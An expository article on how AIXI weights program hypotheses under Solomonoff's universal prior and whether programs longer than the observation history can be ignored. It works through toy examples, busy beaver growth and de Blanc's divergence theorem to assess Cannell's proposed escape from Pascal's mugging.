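# Program length, observation length and Pascal's mugging in AIXI

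## How does AIXI form its beliefs, and what does an observation rule out?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, introduced by Marcus Hutter in 2000. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the world, gives shorter programs more weight, discards programs that contradict its observations, and then takes the action with the highest average reward across the remaining programs. No physical computer could run AIXI, and theorists value it mainly as a standard of comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper limit on the Legg-Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

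Pascal's mugging is a problem for agents that maximise expected reward or expected utility. A tiny probability of an enormous but finite payoff can determine what such an agent does, even though the payoff will almost certainly never come. AIXI seems vulnerable because it keeps improbable hypotheses in its calculation. In 2011 a contributor to an internet forum proposed that AIXI escapes the problem because programs much longer than the agent's record of observations stop mattering. Judging that proposal requires knowing exactly how AIXI weights its hypotheses and how a new observation changes those weights.

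### Programs as hypotheses

In 1936 Alan Turing described a very simple kind of computer with an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a fixed table of rules that determines each step. Some of these machines, called universal, can imitate every other one when given a description of it. An ordinary computer with unlimited memory would be universal. A program is the string of bits that the universal machine takes as its instructions. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that programs can describe essentially any environment that science deals with, because a machine can follow a model made of precise rules.

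Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that runs on a fixed universal machine, U, and responds to the agent's actions. In each cycle, the agent acts, then the program reads the action and outputs a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The output can depend on past and current actions but not future ones. The agent's observation history, x, is everything it has perceived so far, written as n bits. A program is consistent if its output, given the actions the agent took, matches every bit of x.

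AIXI gives a program of L bits the weight 2^-L. It admits only self-delimiting programs, whose bits determine where they end, so no program is the beginning of another. If 0110 is a program, for example, then 01101 is not. This restriction keeps the total weight finite. There are 2^L bit strings of length L, so if every string counted as a program, the strings of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. The weight 2^-L is also the probability that a series of fair coin tosses begins with a particular program of L bits. Under the restriction, no series can begin with two different programs, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. The weights are therefore the probabilities of mutually exclusive events, so they sum to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality.

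The same machinery yields a measure of how complicated a string is. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

$$K(x) = \min\{L(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A short loop can print the 9s, but no program for the random digits is much shorter than one that contains them all. A program like this, which stores its output literally instead of generating it from a pattern, is a noise program. Every string has one, so K(x) can never exceed the string's length n by much. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives an upper bound of n + 2 log₂ n bits plus a constant, where the logarithmic term is for encoding the string's length. For a million bits of data, the logarithmic term is about 40 bits. Most strings have no description shorter than themselves.

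### The universal prior

Before it has seen anything, how likely should the agent think it that its percepts will begin with x? The answer that AIXI uses goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work of 1964. Leaving actions aside for a moment, it is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-L(p)}$$

The star means that the program's output must begin with x but may continue in any way or stop there. The sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer produce x if they lost any bits from the end. Without that condition, the sum would count a program again for every way of adding extra bits that it doesn't need to produce x. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) describes M(x) as the probability that the machine's output starts with x when fair coin flips fill its input tape.

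Each extra bit of length exactly halves a program's prior probability. Rathmanner and Hutter derive this from an assumption of complete impartiality. Suppose some program of at most 12 bits governs the world, and all 4,096 strings of 12 bits are equally likely. A program that needs only 3 bits works whatever the other nine are, so it accounts for 2^9 = 512 of the strings, while a program that needs all 12 accounts for one. The shorter program is therefore 512 times as likely, although the derivation assumes no preference for simplicity. The choice of 12 is arbitrary, and a program of L bits keeps a share of 2^-L as the maximum length grows without limit.

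The shortest program that produces x makes the largest single contribution to M(x), and each additional bit halves a program's contribution. M(x) is therefore at least about 2^-K(x), and not much more. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), the negative logarithm of M(x) differs from K(x) by at most a term of the order of the logarithm of the string's length. Longer programs still contribute, since Solomonoff's prior combines Occam's preference for the simplest explanation with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts. Because of Epicurus's advice, a program in which the mugger's claim is true keeps some weight as long as it fits the observations.

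Neither K(x) nor M(x) is computable. Running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest that has printed x so far gives an upper bound on K(x) that improves with time. But a shorter program may still be running, and no general method can determine whether it will ever print x. The running total for M(x) rises as more programs turn out to produce x, but no general method can determine how much further it will rise. AIXI is therefore uncomputable too. Hutter also constructed a computable relative, AIXItl, which outperforms every agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl itself needs of the order of t · 2^l steps. Here l limits the length of the agents' programs, not the length of the observation history.

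### How AIXI chooses

Let a stand for actions, e for percepts, r for the reward inside a percept, q for a program that serves as a hypothesis, and π for a policy, a complete plan that fixes the agent's action for every possible history. In cycle k AIXI picks

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a}\;\max_{\pi}\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_{k-1})\,=\,e_1\ldots e_{k-1}} 2^{-L(q)}\,\bigl(r_k + r_{k+1} + \cdots + r_m\bigr)$$

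The bracket on the right contains the rewards the agent would collect from now until its last cycle, m, if it followed the policy π in the world that q describes. The factor before it is the weight of q. The condition under the sum restricts it to consistent programs, which, given the actions the agent took, return exactly the percepts it received. The inner maximum is over the policies that fit the agent's past and continue with action a, and the outer maximum selects the action whose best continuation scores highest. Dividing by the total weight of the consistent programs would turn the weights into probabilities. Hutter leaves this division out because it would multiply every action's score by the same constant, which cannot change which action scores highest.

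The formula assumes that there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, that each reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum, r_max, and that the lifetime m is finite. Without these assumptions, the sums might not converge and a best action might not exist. The finite lifetime is a convenience, and other versions do without it. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) covers both a finite lifetime and an infinite one with discounted rewards. Hutter's article describes a hypothetical agent with something like a video camera. The agent exchanges about 2^16 bits with the world per cycle, has lived through about 2^24 cycles, and has a lifetime of 2^32 cycles. Its record so far would be roughly 2^40 bits, or about a trillion.

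The rule sets no minimum weight for a program to count. A program with a weight of 2^-1000 enters the sum in the same way as the program with the highest weight, and it can determine which action AIXI chooses if the reward it predicts is large enough.

### What a new bit does to the weights

Given the actions, a deterministic program assigns probability 1 to one sequence of percepts and 0 to all others. Bayes' rule, which Hutter (2007) states for hypotheses in general in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability it gave to the data, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. For a deterministic program that probability is 1 or 0, so an observation either leaves the program's weight unchanged before the division or rules the program out permanently. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial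 Intelligence*, describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of machines that have become inconsistent with the data. The posterior weight of a remaining program is its prior weight divided by the total prior weight of all remaining programs.

A toy example with four kinds of program illustrates this. Each percept is a single bit, actions are ignored, and the program lengths are assumed. Program A prints 0 forever and takes 3 bits. Program C prints four 0s and then only 1s, and takes 7 bits. Program D is a noise program. Its 2-bit header makes the machine copy the bits that follow, so reproducing n observations takes 2 + n bits. Program E prints 0s until step 1000, then delivers a large reward, and takes 12 bits. The agent has seen 0000.

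All four programs fit. Their weights are 2^-3 for A, 2^-6 for D (two bits of header and four of data), 2^-7 for C and 2^-12 for E. Multiplying these weights by 4,096 gives the whole numbers below. The posterior weights in brackets are calculated as if no other programs existed.

| Program | Length in bits | After four 0s | After five 0s | After 999 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0 | 3 | 512 (84.1%) | 512 (93.9%) | 512 (99.8%) |
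| D: literal copy | 2 + n | 64 (10.5%) | 32 (5.9%) | 2^-989 (almost nothing) |
| C: four 0s, then 1s | 7 | 32 (5.3%) | discarded | discarded |
| E: 0s until step 1000, then a large reward | 12 | 1 (0.16%) | 1 (0.18%) | 1 (0.19%) |

The fifth 0 rules out C, which predicted a 1. D loses half its weight, because copying one more observation takes one more bit. A and E both predicted the 0, so their weights stay the same, but their posterior weights rise because the total has shrunk. E's posterior weight rises even though the observation gives no evidence of a reward at step 1000.

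The ratio of A to E is 512 to 1 after four observations and still 512 to 1 after 999. Only step 1000 can separate them. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives AIXI's update rule from a requirement of consistency over time, under which the relative belief in environments that remain possible does not change. Solomonoff proved that predictions from M converge to the true probabilities in any computable world, but the agent still has no reason to shift weight between two programs that agree about the past.

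Because AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected reward, this constant ratio sets a constant threshold for acting on E. Suppose that an action loses one unit of reward if A is right and gains R units if E is right, and ignore the other programs. The weighted loss is 512 × 1 and the weighted gain is 1 × R, so AIXI takes the action whenever R is above 512. The threshold is the same at steps 5, 50 and 900.

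The full sum includes infinitely many more candidate programs, such as one that switches to 1s after five 0s, one that switches after six, and so on. Each further 0 rules out one of these. Programs like E, with the surprise at a later step, remain candidates as long as that step is still ahead.

### Noisy worlds

Hypotheses that fix every bit in advance can still handle a noisy world, as D shows. D is a family of programs, because any data can follow its 2-bit header. For n data bits there are 2^n programs, each 2 + n bits long, and their total weight is 2^-2, or a quarter, whatever n is. After the agent has seen 0000, one member with four data bits is left, with a weight of 64 in the units of the table. It has two continuations of weight 32, one with 0 and one with 1, and the fifth observation rules out the one with 1. An agent that gives weight to the entire family expects 0 and 1 equally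 at every step, as it would if it believed in a fair coin.

Other kinds of chance work in the same way. A program can state a statistical law in a few bits and then include verbatim the extra bits that specify the outcomes the law leaves undetermined. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of two doors, one hiding a cat and the other a dog. Each possible arrangement is definite, but someone who gives one arrangement a probability of 60 per cent has a probabilistic belief about what is behind the left door. They report that a mixture over deterministic programs and a mixture over all suitable probabilistic environments, each weighted by complexity, agree up to a constant factor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that AIXI's universal machine is deterministic, while the agent's model of its environment is stochastic because it is a distribution over programs.

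In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter assumes that for an agent in a noisy world, K(x) grows in proportion to the amount of data, because every bit of noise has to appear somewhere in the program, while the rules that govern the world stay short. A program that reproduces a noisy history exactly is therefore long, even if the physics behind that history is simple.

Some programs print x and then nothing more, either because they halt or because they run forever without further output. They count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). Any further percept rules these programs out. Until then, the standard formula in effect assigns them no further reward. Some researchers interpret the missing weight as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, find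 it just as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. They illustrate the first interpretation with an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while another ends everything with probability one half and otherwise gives a reward of 2. If the reward at step t is weighted by 2^-t, always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth only 2/3.

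### The choice of machine

All the lengths so far depend on the universal machine U. A string with a short program on one machine may need a longer one on another, just as a task may take one line in one programming language and ten in another. A program written for machine F1 also runs on F2 if an interpreter for F1 precedes it, so a string's complexity on F2 exceeds its complexity on F1 by at most the length of that interpreter, which is the same for every string. This additive constant is what Hutter means when he writes that AIXI depends slightly on the machine.

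How much the choice of machine matters depends on the question. If the history runs to a trillion bits, a constant of a few thousand bits makes no difference to whether it compresses well. The constant matters more when comparing two surviving hypotheses, because their relative weight depends on it exponentially. Even if interpreters of only ten bits translate in both directions between the first machine and a second one, A might need 13 bits on the second machine and E only 2. E would then outweigh A by 2,048 to 1, whereas on the first machine A outweighed E by 512 to 1. Further 0s would not correct either ratio.

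Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They reply that such a machine would need the string built into its design, and they ask for a natural machine, one without built-in biases. One possible test is whether the machine has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine, but nobody has agreed on the reference, and Rathmanner and Hutter concede that naturalness has no rigorous definition. The choice of machine matters because under some universal priors AIXI never comes to act well, a result restated in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). The 512 to 1 ratio in the example therefore depends on the machine chosen as well as on A and E, and the agent can't observe anything before step 1000 that would show whether that machine was a fair choice.

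## Why can a payoff grow faster than the prior shrinks?

In the toy example, program E was nine bits longer than program A, and a reward more than 2^9 = 512 times what the agent gave up by acting was enough to offset E's lower prior. In general, the payoff from a consistent program b bits longer than its rival has to exceed 2^b times that loss. The agent's exposure to a mugging therefore depends on how large a payoff a program of a given length can produce.

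### Yudkowsky's mugger

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI risk researcher, posed the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers, explained below. The payout hypothesis is that the stranger will do exactly what he threatens.

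Yudkowsky grants that this hypothesis is much more complicated than its English wording suggests. Our world would have to be a simulation inside a larger world that can run arbitrarily large finite machines, and the stranger would have to be in contact with an operator there. Specifying all of this takes a long program, so the hypothesis has a tiny weight under the universal prior. Yudkowsky illustrates such a weight with a decimal point, enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. With three million zeros, this fraction would be the weight of a program of about ten million bits. Multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for all practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

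Yudkowsky aims the example at Solomonoff induction because the universal prior depends only on a program's length, and not on its running time, its memory use or the size of the numbers it computes. He asks whether these should matter too, but leaves the question open. A person would probably laugh at the stranger and keep the money. An AI that calculated probabilities by some bounded version of Solomonoff induction would have no such reaction, and would do whatever the calculation favoured. Yudkowsky himself wouldn't pay, but he admits that he can't formulate the criterion by which he rejects the calculation.

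Yudkowsky finds Pascal's original wager, which promises an infinite reward for believing in God, easy to dismiss. There are countless possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and one can argue that the infinite payoffs cancel out because infinities all seem to be the same size. The mugger's payoff is finite, and finite payoffs cancel only if the probabilities on both sides match exactly. Any slight difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would outweigh everything else the agent cares about.

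### Up-arrow notation

The computer scientist Donald Knuth devised the notation to express repeated operations. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3↑3 = 3^3 = 27. Two arrows repeat the power: a↑↑b is a tower of b copies of a, which one works out from the top down. The values rise quickly:

- 2↑↑2 = 2^2 = 4
- 2↑↑3 = 2^4 = 16
- 2↑↑4 = 2^16 = 65,536
- 2↑↑5 = 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits

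Printing all the digits of 10↑↑3 would take a stack of paper a thousand feet high, according to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), and 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms.

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 2↑↑↑3 is 2↑↑(2↑↑2) = 65,536, and 2↑↑↑4 is a tower of 65,536 twos. With threes, 3↑↑3 is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes. The stranger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, has a fourth arrow and equals 3↑↑↑(3↑↑↑3).

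A penalty of the form 2^-L does little to shrink these numbers. Multiplying 2^65,536 by 2^-1000 gives 2^64,536, which still has more than 19,000 digits. A program must be about log₂ N bits long for its penalty to cancel a payoff of N, and taking the logarithm of a tower of twos removes only one two. A payoff of 2↑↑6 would therefore require a program of 2↑↑5 bits.

### What 56 bits can do

AIXI's rewards have a ceiling, so payoffs of this size are possible only for a similar agent without one. For such an agent, small Turing machines show concretely how long a program has to be before its payoff outgrows its penalty.

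A machine with six states that reads and writes only 0s and 1s has a table of 12 rules, one for each combination of a state and the symbol under the head. Each rule either stops the machine or makes it write one of two symbols, move in one of two directions and enter one of six states, which gives 1 + 24 = 25 options. There are therefore 25^12 possible tables, or about 6 × 10^16, and 56 bits are enough to give each one its own number. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula, (2ns + 1)^(ns) tables for n states and s symbols.

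Some of these machines run forever. In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó asked how long the others can run. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that a halting two-symbol machine with n states can take when it starts on a tape of 0s. Suppose a machine's payoff equals the number of steps it takes, and its weight is 2^-L, where L is the number of bits needed to specify its table.

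| States | Bits for the table | Longest run, in steps | Longest run × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 6 | 7 × 10^-4 |
| 3 | 23 | 21 | 2.5 × 10^-6 |
| 4 | 33 | 107 | 1.2 × 10^-8 |
| 5 | 44 | 47,176,870 | 2.7 × 10^-6 |
| 6 | 56 | more than 2↑↑↑5 | more than 2↑↑↑5 × 2^-56 |

For machines with up to five states, the penalty far outweighs the payoff. Even the best five-state machine has a weighted payoff of less than three millionths of a unit. With six states, the longest halting run exceeds 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number equals 2↑↑(2↑↑65,536), a tower of twos whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. Multiplying it by the penalty of 2^-56 only subtracts 56 from the exponent of the bottom two, which is a negligible change to an exponent that large.

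Besides the table, a complete hypothesis must contain an interpreter for the machine and code that reproduces the agent's observations and converts steps into reward. If these additions took a million bits, the penalty would subtract another million from the exponent, and the result would still be far too large to write in digits.

The record for six-state machines has grown in large jumps. In 2007 the number of steps in the longest known run had nearly 3,000 digits, according to Quanta Magazine, and by 2010 it had more than 30,000. In 2022 it passed 10↑↑15. In June 2025 a contributor known only as mxdys found a machine that runs for more steps than a tower of ten million tens, and nine days later announced the machine that gives the bound of 2↑↑↑5. *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* gives a sharper bound for that machine, 2↑↑(2↑↑(2↑↑9)). The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page still listed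 it as the record holder in autumn 2026, with a run of more than 10↑↑(10↑↑(10↑↑8)) steps.

To support the bound, researchers used Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, to verify that the machine halts. They estimated the number of steps by hand, using rules of the machine's behaviour that Coq had also verified, as Blanchard and colleagues explain.

Shawn Ligocki, who has held the six-state record, explains in a comment on Aaronson's post how a table with 12 entries can generate such a number. The machine computes a fast-growing function, divides the result by a small number and checks the remainder. It halts on one particular remainder and otherwise applies the function again to the new, larger number. The function is multiplication in the five-state champion, exponentiation in the record machine of 2022 and the two-arrow operation in the current champion. The current champion therefore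 needs only a few rounds to reach three arrows. Each machine builds its function by repeating a simpler one in a loop, starting from addition.

Adding a seventh state to the Turing machine lengthens its table from 56 bits to 69, which divides its prior weight by 2^13 = 8,192. The best known lower bound on the longest halting run rises from an expression with three arrows in Knuth's up-arrow notation to one with eleven.

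This growth continues in larger machines. Suppose some computable function f(n) were at least as large as S(n) for every n. We could then tell whether an n-state machine halts by running it for f(n) steps, because a machine still running after that would never stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can settle this question, so no such f exists, and S(n) exceeds every computable function for infinitely many n. The prior reduces the weight of a program of length L by a factor of 2^L, which is a computable function of L, and so is any larger factor one could calculate from the program.

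### De Blanc's theorem

Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the mugging in the summer of 2006 with Nick Hay, Marcello Herreshoff and Peter de Blanc. De Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University, turned it into a theorem, without a mugger, about the sum over all hypotheses.

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, begins with a simple agent that puts whole numbers into an unknown function and assigns a utility to each output. After trying finitely many inputs, the agent considers a new one. Its hypotheses include computable functions that return the correct output for every input already tried and an output of enormous value for every other input. No finite set of trials can rule out all of these functions. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of the new input doesn't converge if the utility function is computable and unbounded.

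*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and perceives in cycles, as AIXI does. It makes two main assumptions.

The first condition is that the prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a lower bound on this probability can be computed from the environment's program. The universal prior satisfies this condition even though it is uncomputable, because an environment with a program of L bits has a weight of at least 2^-L, and counting the program's bits gives L.

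The second assumption is that utility depends only on the agent's percepts and has no upper limit. It must also be possible to compute, for at least some beginnings of percept sequences, a lower bound on utility that holds whatever percepts follow. Among sequences that start with the agent's actual history, these lower bounds must rise without limit. A simple example is an agent that cares only about the reward in its next percept, where this reward can be any whole number. De Blanc suggests that tying utility to percepts may be his most questionable assumption. He compares it to a person caring about perceiving their family and friends instead of about the family and friends themselves.

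The proof then goes through four steps.

**A sequence with no computable bound.** We can list and number all programs that take no input and, if they halt, output a whole number. Let B(j) be the largest output of any program numbered up to j. B(j) exceeds every computable function f infinitely often, for much the same reason as S(n) does. If it exceeded f only finitely often, adding a constant to f would give a computable function F that was always larger than B. But we can write a program that finds its own number in the list, m, and then outputs F(m). B(m) is then at least F(m), which contradicts F always being larger than B.

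For each program in the list, de Blanc constructs an environment that replays the agent's history exactly. The environment also runs the program to get a number g, then searches for a continuation of the history with a guaranteed utility of at least g. In the simple case, it puts a reward of g in the next percept. For more complicated utilities, the procedure that finds a lower bound on utility may run forever on some continuations, so the environment works on all of them in parallel, a few steps at a time, until it finds a suitable one. It then outputs this continuation whatever the agent does. The computation may take an enormous number of steps between two percepts, but this doesn't affect the environment's weight.

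**The effect of updating.** Each constructed environment q assigns probability 1 to the history x, so its posterior weight, P(q | x), is its prior weight divided by P(x), the total probability of x under the prior. Since P(x) is at most 1, updating cannot lower q's weight, just as it did not lower E's in the toy example.

**Infinitely many large terms.** Take the environments built from the programs numbered up to j, and consider the smallest of their guaranteed weights. One divided by this weight is a computable function of j, so B(j) exceeds it for infinitely many j. For each such j, take the program that outputs B(j). The environment built from it yields a utility of at least B(j), while its weight is at least 1/B(j), and their product is at least 1. No single environment can account for all these cases, since its utility is a fixed number and B(j) grows without limit. The sum

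$$\sum_{q} P(q \mid x)\, U(q)$$

therefore contains infinitely many different terms of at least 1. Here U(q) is the utility the agent would get in environment q under the policy in question. Such a sum can't settle on a finite value.

### What the agent is left with

De Blanc concludes that if utility is computably unbounded from above, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or +∞. If it is computably unbounded from below, expected utility is either undefined or −∞. If both conditions hold, expected utility is undefined, because the sum contains infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of at most −1. Adding the terms in different orders can give different results, and the hypotheses provide no basis for choosing one order.

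Paying the mugger and refusing both have an infinite or undefined expected utility, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent pays. Comparing expected utilities can't settle this choice or any other the agent faces, whether or not anyone has threatened the agent.

The difference in expected utility between two actions, a and b, can also be undefined. De Blanc's environments arguably drop out of this difference because they pay out whatever the agent does, but a small change to the construction makes the payoff depend on the action. The changed environment delivers its huge payoff only if the agent's next action is a, and otherwise outputs an unchanging filler with some fixed utility. This takes a few more bits and leaves the growth of the payoffs intact, so the difference contains infinitely many terms of at least 1. Other environments reward b in the same way and contribute infinitely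 many terms of at most −1, so the difference is undefined.

De Blanc states the theorem for an agent that has completed n cycles, where n can be any finite number. A longer history requires longer programs, because each environment has to replay it. Storing n bits literally takes little more than n bits of program, so a history of a trillion bits reduces the prior weights by a factor of up to roughly 2^(10^12). This factor is the same for every environment in the list, and B(j) eventually exceeds it, as it does any other computable quantity. Dividing by P(x) then offsets some or all of the reduction. The agent's expected utilities therefore diverge after any finite history, just as they did before its first percept.

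A mugging is a separate problem from a divergent sum. The sum diverges because of an infinite series of ever longer programs, whereas a mugging needs only one program with a large enough payoff. The six-state machine suggests that this program can be fairly short.

### Four ways out

De Blanc lists four assumptions that one could give up. He suggests that the simplest change may be to bound the utility function, which guarantees that every expected utility is finite. In his 2007 paper, he proves that for the simpler agent with a computable utility function, expected utilities converge if and only if the utility function is bounded.

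Another option is a utility function that depends on something other than percepts. The theorem would no longer apply, but whether expected utility is finite would depend on the function. De Blanc thinks his argument might extend to some of these functions.

Utility could also be uncomputable. De Blanc gives the example of a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the percept sequence. This utility is unbounded, but he states that its expected value is finite under any policy. This is true for his illustrative prior, which gives the i-th program a weight proportional to 2^-i. The i-th program's output has a complexity of at most roughly log₂ i, and the weights shrink much faster than this logarithm grows.

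But the example fails for AIXI's prior. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and each has a program of about n + 2 log₂ n bits, so together they have a weight of at least 1/n², up to a constant factor. Most of them have a complexity close to n, so strings of length n contribute about 1/n to the expected utility, and the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. For the expected utility to be finite, an uncomputable utility must also grow slowly enough for the prior in use.

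The remaining option is to exclude some computable environments, for example by excluding every program longer than the observation history. Only finitely many programs would remain, and each contributes a finite amount, so the sum would be finite. But the rule would still admit a program built around the six-state machine if compressing the history saves more bits than the machine and its reward code take up. That one program could then determine what the agent does.

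## What is the proposal to cut off hypotheses at the length of the history?

In December 2011 Jacob Cannell, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposed the length bound in *The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle*. He argued that programs longer than AIXI's observation history have no effect on its choices, so AIXI's design needs no added rule to exclude them.

Cannell wrote the post after reading an exchange on the blog of the mathematician John Baez. The novelist Greg Egan had accused Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of contriving probabilities for immensely unlikely scenarios so that their own projects came out ahead in expected value. Yudkowsky replied that he put the risk from badly built AI above 10 per cent, and that he would drop the subject if someone could show the risk was below 1 per cent. Cannell wanted a more general reason why immensely improbable scenarios never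 control a rational agent's decision, however large the payoff.

His principle concerns any set F of futures that might follow an action:

$$EU(F) \to 0 \quad\text{as}\quad p(F) \to 0$$

Here p(F) is the probability of the set F, and EU(F) is its contribution to expected utility, found by multiplying each future's utility by its probability and adding the results. Cannell originally claimed that this holds for every utility function.

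To explain why, Cannell ranks the possible outcomes of handing over the five dollars from most to least probable. At the top of the list, the mugger is joking, lying or crazy. Further down, the world is a simulation but the mugger is still lying. Much further down, he really has magic powers and uses them as he said. At the bottom are worlds whose programs are more complex than everything the agent has observed. In these worlds the agent's past is random, and no law connects it to the future. After the agent pays, the universe might dissolve into white noise, a god might appear and grant infinite heaven or infinite hell, or the mugger might turn into jellybeans. Cannell argues that the rewards across all these outcomes add up to zero.

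A reader asked whether the probability falls fast enough to outweigh the reward in the worlds where the mugger delivers. Cannell admitted that he hadn't considered the speed. But he had already suggested that programs longer than the history eventually dominate, and he now used this to set a threshold probability of about 2^-n for a history of n bits. He estimated that a thirty-year-old has taken in perhaps 10^16 bits, or roughly ten million for every second of life, which would put the threshold at 2^-(10^16). The threshold doesn't depend on the mugger's words or the size of his threat, so if Cannell is right, a mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

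### From noise programs to a bound

Cannell gave a more detailed argument in the comments on *The Generalized Anti-Pascal Principle*. He groups the programs in AIXI's sum by their length, L:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{L} 2^{-L} \sum_{p\,:\,L(p)=L} T(p)\,U(p,a)$$

T(p) is 1 if program p is consistent with the history and 0 if it isn't. U(p,a) is the utility the agent gets in the world of p if it takes action a. Like Hutter's formula, this one does not divide by the total weight of the consistent programs.

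Before the agent has observed anything, T is 1 for every program. Cannell counts about 2^L programs of length L, and the average of their utilities is the mean utility over all possible worlds. The agent can't make any useful decision at this point. Observations help because they remove programs, and the remaining ones can have a different average utility.

Noise programs are the simplest case. If their header takes c bits, none shorter than n + c bits can reproduce the history, and exactly one of n + c bits can. Each further bit can be either 0 or 1 without affecting the fit with the history, so the number of consistent noise programs doubles with every bit of length and equals

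$$2^{\,L-n-c}$$

If the history is 1,000 bits long and the header is two bits, there is one consistent noise program of 1,002 bits, 1,024 of 1,012 bits, and about a million of 1,022 bits.

The extra bits determine what the agent observes next, so the futures of these programs are random. Suppose each future is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average over 1,024 of them is typically about 1/32 away from zero, and the average over a million is about 1/1000 away. As the programs get longer, their average utility approaches the mean, which Cannell sets at zero by choosing the scale of the utility function.

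AIXI's rewards lie between 0 and r_max, so their mean is above zero. This doesn't affect the argument, because a noise program prints the same bits whatever the agent does. The mean is therefore the same for paying and refusing, and it cancels when the agent compares the two.

Cannell concludes that the mugger's threat can influence AIXI only if some program consistent with the history, and shorter than it, makes the threat come true. He calls this condition a "likelihood bound" and writes that AIXI essentially stops considering theories beyond it.

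One commenter objected that the likely scenarios matter too, because without the value of the five dollars the agent has no obvious reason to refuse. Cannell replied that the mugger could ask for almost nothing, such as a glance lasting a nanosecond, and that even this might not be worth it to the agent. That is true only if what remains of the long programs' contribution after cancellation is smaller than what the agent loses by glancing. An average that approaches zero doesn't guarantee this.

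### The bound in the toy example

Program E, with its large reward at step 1000, takes 12 bits. After ten 0s the history is 10 bits long, so the length bound excludes E. The noise program D, with its two-bit header, also takes 12 bits, so E is no shorter than a literal copy of the data. E would still not be below the limit if the header were counted, since the limit would then be 12 bits. After twenty 0s, the history is 20 bits long and D takes 22 bits, so the bound admits E whether or not the header is counted.

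Program A still outweighs E by 512 to 1 at both points. Suppose an action loses one unit if A is right and gains 10,000 if E is right. Ignoring D, an agent that counted both programs in full would take the action at both points. An agent that enforced the length bound would refuse after ten 0s and accept after twenty, although none of the observations in between favoured E over A. Cannell claims that AIXI's full sum contains other long programs that offset E's reward while the history is still short, but the toy example has no such programs.

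### Earlier versions of the idea

People had suggested cancellation from the beginning. In 2007 a commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that typing the letters QWERTYUIOP might cause immense suffering in a world outside our simulation. Nobody refrains from typing them, because typing them might equally prevent such suffering. Another commenter replied that the mugger's case is different because he has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

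Cannell credits an earlier form of his principle to another forum contributor, SilasBarta. In the version that appeared on the forum in 2010, a hypothesis has to be very long to connect an enormous payoff with handing over five dollars. An agent that considers hypotheses of that length must also consider others of similar probability in which paying has the opposite effect. The mugger has offered no evidence for one over the other, so the two roughly cancel.

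The objection to this version was that a threat is evidence for one side. A man with a gun who demands money could be planning to shoot only those who pay, but given what we know about muggers, he is much more likely to be planning to shoot those who refuse. If he claims to have a black hole generator instead, he is less credible, but paying still seems more likely to prevent the harm than to cause it. One participant replied that people who visibly give in to such threats will attract more of them, and that the threats may then no longer be evidence of anything.

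Cannell's version relies on averaging over an exponentially growing number of random futures, and it doesn't require each hypothesis to have an exact opposite. It also gives a length at which the averaging begins. This makes it more precise than the earlier version and easier to test.

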